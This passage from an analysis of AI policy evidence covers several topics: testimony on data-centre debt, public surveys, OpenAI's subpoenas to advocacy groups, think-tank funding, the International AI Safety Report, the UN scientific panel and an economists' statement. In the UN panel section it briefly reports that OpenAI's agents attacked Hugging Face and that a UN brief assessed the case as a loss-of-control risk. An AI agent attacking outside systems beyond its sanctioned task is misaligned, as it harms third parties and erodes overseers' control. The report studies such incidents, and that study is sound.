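Myers West testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Because that committee deals with finance, she focused more on debt than on monopoly prices. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first three months of the year, 71% more than a year earlier. Companies increasingly borrow to pay for them, sometimes through separate legal entities whose debts do not appear in the parent company's accounts.

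She says the danger comes from how much depends on a few buyers. OpenAI has promised to spend $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. If its revenue falls short, suppliers that borrowed to build for it could struggle to repay their lenders, including pension funds. The risk is structural because all the contracts depend on the same forecast, even if each one is sensible by itself.

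Nearly every claim in the testimony has a footnote, which lets readers check it, and some of the claims are weaker than they first appear:

- The testimony cites Korinek and Vipra when it claims that laws and policies have concentrated control of AI in a few companies. Their paper mainly attributes the tendency towards concentration to costs and technology, and describes fierce competition between labs.
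- It sets $121 billion of borrowing by big technology companies in 2025 beside a forecast of more than $500 billion for 2026. The headline of the Reuters article it cites describes the second figure as global AI debt, so the two may not cover the same borrowers.
- It says that wholesale electricity prices for households near data centres have risen by as much as 267% in five years. Households do not pay wholesale prices, and their bills also include the cost of power lines and other charges, so the bills will usually have risen by a much smaller percentage.

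None of this refutes the central argument about debt and dependence. But a senator who repeated the 267% figure as a rise in household bills would be easy to contradict, and opponents could use the mistake to dismiss the rest.

The testimony also warns that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth, without estimating how likely that is. It calculates elsewhere that a $1 trillion fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion. At the same ratio, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $700 billion, enough to cause a serious recession. The scenario deserves the committee's attention, but officials would need to know how likely it is to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

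### Asking the public

Other civil-society groups collect their own evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, repeatedly surveys people about AI, because officials who want the public to trust a technology need to know what people think of it. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), it and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 3,513 people across the United Kingdom in late 2024. The researchers included extra people from groups that surveys often miss, such as those on low incomes, to report these groups' views separately.

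They asked about particular uses, such as facial recognition in policing and software that assesses benefit claims, because people may welcome one use and fear another. 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the survey two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

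No AI company could have supplied this evidence from its usage data, which leaves out people who avoid its products. However, the survey shows what people want, not whether a particular rule would work. People can also easily favour regulation when a question does not mention its drawbacks. The next survey would be more useful to a minister if it also asked people to choose between, for example, a quicker medical diagnosis and a longer safety review.

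The Ada Lovelace Institute could repeat the survey partly because the Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity, set up the institute in 2018 and has supported it since. Many other groups depend on project grants lasting one or two years. Such a grant might pay for one survey, but measuring a change requires at least two. An application for data under the EU's Digital Services Act can take most of a year, so the grant could also run out while researchers were still waiting.

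### OpenAI's subpoenas

Small organisations are also vulnerable to legal pressure. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a man brought legal papers from OpenAI to Tyler Johnston's home on 19 August 2025. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI also sent a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California bill to make leading AI developers publish their safety plans.

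According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the recipients of the subpoenas say OpenAI demanded private communications about the bill and information about their contacts and funders, especially Elon Musk. They saw the demands as an attempt to intimidate them.

OpenAI explains the subpoenas differently. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in his lawsuit against the company. According to The Decoder, Kwon said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence and find out whether competitors had ties to the groups. He added that it is normal for a sheriff's deputy to deliver such papers, and that OpenAI had only commented on how SB 53 fitted with other standards and had not opposed it.

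Kwon's explanation accounts for some of the demands better than others. A company that suspects its opponent in court of paying its critics has a legitimate reason to ask who funds them. It is much less clear why a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure would require private messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

Johnston said that his organisation, the Midas Project, had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that, according to Johnston, insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of the news coverage. Being uninsured could damage an organisation with one employee more than the subpoena, because Johnston would have to pay personally or close it if a company sued him over a report.

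The subpoenas did not stop the bill, which became law in September 2025. OpenAI later won its trial against Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026). The trial was about Musk's claims and did not decide whether OpenAI had been entitled to its critics' messages. Other small groups may still hesitate to criticise the company, and nobody can measure how many reports this prevents.

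### Who funds civil society

Groups that accept no money from AI companies need other funders. The largest funder concerned with catastrophic risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another organisation, for AI policy fellows who worked in Congress. Critics feared that this would draw attention away from harms people already face.

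However, its influence runs in more than one direction. It is a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which supported Vipra's work on market concentration, a subject that interests people worried about present harms at least as much as those worried about catastrophe.

Foundations focused on present harms have their own preferences. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better. MacArthur has also supported AI Now. A group that receives such grants because it criticises technology companies might find it hard to say that the market is working well, even if its evidence supports that conclusion.

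Companies fund think tanks too. ITIF has listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its supporters, all of which would benefit from less aggressive competition policy. Brookings, which published Vipra and Korinek's 2023 paper, discloses support from the same three companies and Meta. Yet the paper recommends limits on their power, so a donor's interests do not always determine a paper's conclusions. Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, but his case for regulating leading labs remains public.

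Evidence of sponsorship bias in medicine is a good reason to look closely at industry money, but there is no comparable measurement for think tanks or foundations. There is therefore no basis for assuming that all three sources of money distort research equally, or that only one does. Readers can check whether any group, including AI Now and ITIF, names its donors, shares its data and has published something its funders would dislike.

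### When advocacy helps

Advocacy weakens research when a group chooses its conclusion first or hides evidence that does not fit. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies Before the House Committee* (2025) announces testimony on how "Big Tech has rigged the AI market". FTC staff, who had read the companies' own documents, made no such finding. The phrase may appeal to readers who already distrust these companies, but it gives undecided officials reason to wonder what else the group has exaggerated.

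Good research can also fail because nobody promotes it. Korinek and Vipra wrote a careful paper for economists, but few senators read academic journals. Myers West brought the subject to a committee that could act on it and connected market concentration to pensions and electricity bills, which voters care about.

It is harder to show that such work changes a law. In April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, AI Now argued that the Act should cover general-purpose models. The final Act covers them, though it leaves developers to judge whether their own models concentrate power. Many other organisations had also argued for covering these models, and the sudden success of ChatGPT probably persuaded more legislators than any briefing did.

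Advocates may achieve more by asking the government to gather evidence than by asking it to pass a particular law. Myers West urged Congress to use its oversight powers to examine how AI companies finance their data centres. A group such as AI Now can see from public announcements that the same few companies keep investing in and buying from one another, but only an authority with legal powers can make them produce the contracts.

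## Expert panels, joint statements and how much evidence policy needs

An official may have a lab's usage data, a university payroll study and a think tank's testimony on the same question and still not know what conclusion they support together. Experts can help by speaking to governments jointly. Some write a long assessment of the existing research, known as an evidence synthesis, and others sign a short public statement. In 2026 governments received both, but they still had to decide how much evidence they needed before acting.

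### The International AI Safety Report

In 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting series of reports. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), assesses research published before December 2025.

Just over 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most work at universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups, and none lists an AI lab as an affiliation. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts. Australia's nominee, for example, was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, CSIRO. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the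 content.

Labs and civil society take part as reviewers. Eighteen companies commented on a draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So did about 30 civil-society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND, though this category is loose enough to include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The published report names the reviewers but does not include their comments, so readers cannot tell what a lab asked the writers to change.

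AI companies probably have more influence through the research they publish. Bengio and colleagues mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see how much of the text depends on company research. For instance, the estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users may have an unusually strong emotional attachment to it comes from OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders have too little access to real conversations to evaluate such effects.

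On jobs, they conclude that AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks, that early evidence shows no effect on total employment, and that there are "some signs" of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. One study they cite found that writing jobs on an online freelance platform fell by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Economists disagree about future effects on jobs partly because they differ on whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people.

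Expert panels express their confidence mostly in ordinary words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. Without such a definition, one minister may take the word to mean 55% and another 90%.

The evidence is thinner on human autonomy, defined roughly as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and act on them. In an experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Studies have found conflicting results on whether AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, make users more or less lonely.

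Summarising so much research can also introduce errors. Bengio and colleagues write that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. The original study, of Polish colonoscopy clinics, found that the share of examinations done without AI in which doctors detected a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. An official who read only the summary would think the fall much smaller than it was. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused all of the fall.

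Two of the report's writers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. But the report describes the idea that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a wider social harm as "highly speculative", and notes that nobody has a method for measuring it. Ministers therefore get a more cautious claim than the paper's. This caution makes the report credible to governments that disagree with each other, but it also leaves little space for risks with little data. The report has sections on only two systemic risks, labour markets and autonomy, and none on market concentration or nuclear stability.

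### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 members after an open call, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that members serve until February 2029 and must publish a report every year.

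In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel that its mandate was intentionally broad. It covers health, farming and human rights as well as safety. Members may document what scientists agree and disagree about, but may not prescribe policy. Some members work in industry, including Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese at the software company Salesforce. They serve in a personal capacity, but company employees have more say on the panel than in the International AI Safety Report, where they can only comment.

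The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting and a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. A full report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives more attention to economic power than the Safety Report does. It notes that businesses produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at several stages of the chip supply chain. It also warns that governments that rely on taxing work may run short of money if income shifts from workers to a few firms.

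The panel also describes economic forecasts that range from AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output grows tenfold and workers' share of national income falls from about 60% towards zero. Economists and forecasters in a recent survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would improve, so better measurements of AI models would not settle much of the disagreement. The panel argues that AI's economic effects will stay hard to measure unless national statistical agencies get more access to developers' data.

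Some passages show how quickly the members worked. The executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945 without naming a country, while a later page correctly gives the year as 1940 and the country as the United States. More seriously, the panel treats the different results of the American payroll study and the Danish one as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the Danish economists saw the American pattern too, and compared workplaces in a way that the American team could not, so the two studies differ mainly in method. A government that reformed its labour laws to resemble Denmark's because of these results would have misunderstood them.

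The two panels are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both panels rely on many of the same studies. A government should not count their agreement as two separate confirmations.

The UN panel can move quickly when there is an incident to examine. On 21 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it published a brief on the attack. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping the attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel could assess detailed accounts of the attack that OpenAI and METR had already published. A similar brief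 on jobs would be harder to write, because a slow decline in junior hiring has no single date and no log of events.

Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the panel have to balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy, and lose authority if they fail. McNeil (2026) is more critical in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. He objects that how to build computing capacity or attract investment is a political question, whatever the panel's mandate says, and argues that spreading AI quickly to poorer countries would require the same large companies whose power the panel worries about. The second point is persuasive as long as most countries cannot build their own models. The first is less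 so, because a panel that avoided political questions would have almost nothing to tell governments about structural risk.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a statement on AI's economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the four economists who organised it:

- Erik Brynjolfsson directs the lab at Stanford and led the payroll study of young workers.
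- Ajay Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto.
- Anton Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic.
- Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR and used to work at OpenAI.

Lab employees also signed, including OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's Jack Clark, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Another signatory, Simon Johnson, chairs the British government's AI Economics Institute. Reuters counted 15 Nobel laureates among the signatories, but the organisers' announcement the same day gave 16. The organisers' figure is more likely to be right because they kept the list of names.

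The statement is only a few sentences long, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints it in full. It says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people. The statement does not propose a particular law, tax or budget.

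The statement's vagueness allowed people who disagree to sign it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the laureates, wrote that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work. Friar, who also signed, is chief financial officer of a company pursuing that goal. In 2024 Acemoglu also estimated that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, a much smaller change than an industrial revolution. He could sign without contradicting himself because the statement claims only that a much larger change is possible.

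A statement like this can show that an idea has respectable support. Nearly 2,000 people had signed it within days, and the signatories include Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right. A finance minister who wanted to plan for mass job losses could now do so with less fear of ridicule.

The statement cannot show how likely the transformation is, or even what most economists think. People chose whether to sign, and nobody knows how many refused. A survey is better because it also counts those who disagree. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen is a very small sample, but the result gives a different impression from a list of 200 names. The signatures also add no new evidence, since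 many signatories will have read the same few studies. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), an article from Korinek's own business school, calls the statement one contribution to an unsettled debate.

The lab employees' signatures are hard to interpret. They might show that insiders are worried, but a company can promise to support unspecified guardrails without giving anything up. A commitment from the same people to share business usage data with statistical agencies would have helped the research the statement calls for much more.

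The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to the step from "may" to "must". He wrote that the signatories want policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing" because AI might have big effects. He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Korinek says in the organisers' announcement that waiting for certainty means acting too late.

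### Bommasani and Casper on evidence

Both expert panels describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but if governments wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. Two groups of researchers gave different advice on this in 2025. A leading member of each, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, later helped write the International AI Safety Report.

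*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* by Bommasani and 19 co-authors, argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should in turn produce more evidence. It recommends that governments encourage companies to test models before release and require them to disclose more about their safety practices. It also recommends that governments monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from legal threats.

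Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research while resisting regulation. They argue that a high threshold for evidence favours industry, which carries on as before until someone meets it. The available evidence is also biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than new or diffuse ones. The paper lists 15 policies that would help governments find evidence, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

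The two papers agree that governments should use their power to obtain information without waiting for proof of harm. Requiring such proof would be circular, because a company could avoid disclosure by withholding the data that might justify it.

The two groups differ more in their concerns. Bommasani's group worries that governments will act on weak or badly chosen evidence, while Casper's group worries that governments will not act at all. This difference matters for more burdensome measures, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed for powerful new models. A legislator who asks for proof that such models are dangerous may have to wait for the labs to supply it.

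The history of tobacco only partly supports Casper and his co-authors. Tobacco companies hid internal research showing that their products were harmful. There is no sign that any AI lab knows whether AI will gradually deprive people of political influence, so forcing labs to open their files would not answer that question. Casper and his co-authors also chose cases in which delay turned out badly. Cochrane offers nuclear power as an example of the opposite, although people still argue about how much of that industry's decline regulation caused.

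Their point about who controls the evidence is stronger. Officials would have good reason to hold back if a study with full access to a lab's business records found no effect on hiring. They should not treat a lack of evidence the same way if the lab had refused access, because they could learn very little from it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems into three kinds: those on which scientists have not reached a consensus, those where a consensus exists but organisations fail to act on it, and those where new practices clash with established ways of managing risk. More research can help with the first kind, but waiting for it is a poor reason to postpone action on the second.

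### When waiting pays

Suppose a government is considering a scheme that pays companies to give trainees work that AI could do. The government must commit the full cost of $3 billion in advance. If AI is the main reason young people cannot find first jobs, the damage will be $1 billion a year for ten years, and the scheme will prevent all of it from the day the scheme starts. If the main reason is something else, the scheme will achieve nothing. Officials think there is a 40% chance that AI is the main reason. They could find out for certain in two years through a study costing $0.1 billion.

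Acting now is worth $1 billion on average, which is a 40% chance of preventing $10 billion of damage, minus the scheme's $3 billion cost. If the government waits, it pays for the scheme only if the study shows that AI is the cause. The scheme would then prevent the remaining $8 billion of damage, for a net gain of $5 billion. A 40% chance of that gain is worth $2 billion, so waiting is worth $1.9 billion after subtracting the $100 million cost of the study. By waiting, the government risks losing two years of protection but avoids a 60% chance of wasting $3 billion.

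Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting for the study |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Half the damage happens in the first two years | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
| The study has only a 70% chance of being right | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| The study takes five years | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
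| The scheme costs $5 billion | −$1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |

Waiting makes sense when the study is quick and reliable, the damage builds up slowly, and a mistaken policy would be expensive. The last row is closest to Cochrane's view, since a rule that blocked a very useful technology could cost far more than a training scheme. The row above it illustrates the concern of Casper and his co-authors. If a company takes three years to grant access to its data, a two-year study takes five, and a government that was right to wait two years for evidence would have done better to act. Officials can limit this risk by setting a date on which they will decide with whatever evidence they have.

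A government may also be able to start the scheme and the study together. Suppose the scheme costs $0.3 billion a year and the government can cancel it at any time. If the study clears AI, the government would have wasted only $0.6 billion. Starting both together is worth about $2.3 billion, compared with $2.1 billion for waiting until the study is finished. In practice, companies that receive a subsidy will lobby to keep it, so the law should end the scheme automatically unless legislators renew it.

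The 40% chance that AI is to blame in the example is a guess, and officials will rarely agree on such a number. But they can work out how high it would have to be to change their decision. With the original figures, waiting is better as long as the chance is below about 58%, so two advisers who put it at 20% and 50% could both advise the minister to wait.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) propose a similar rule without calculations. They led this assessment for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributions from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. They recommend containing frequent, fast-spreading harms quickly. For harms that build up slowly, such as effects on employment and education, they recommend continued monitoring and early adjustments. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse,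 they want safeguards in place before anyone deploys the system.

By this rule, a government could reasonably spend two years studying junior hiring before adopting an expensive scheme, provided it obtains the payroll and usage data in that time. Nuclear stability is different because the decisive evidence is secret and a mistake could be irreversible. No navy will allow a public study of whether AI can track submarines, so waiting for one would be futile.
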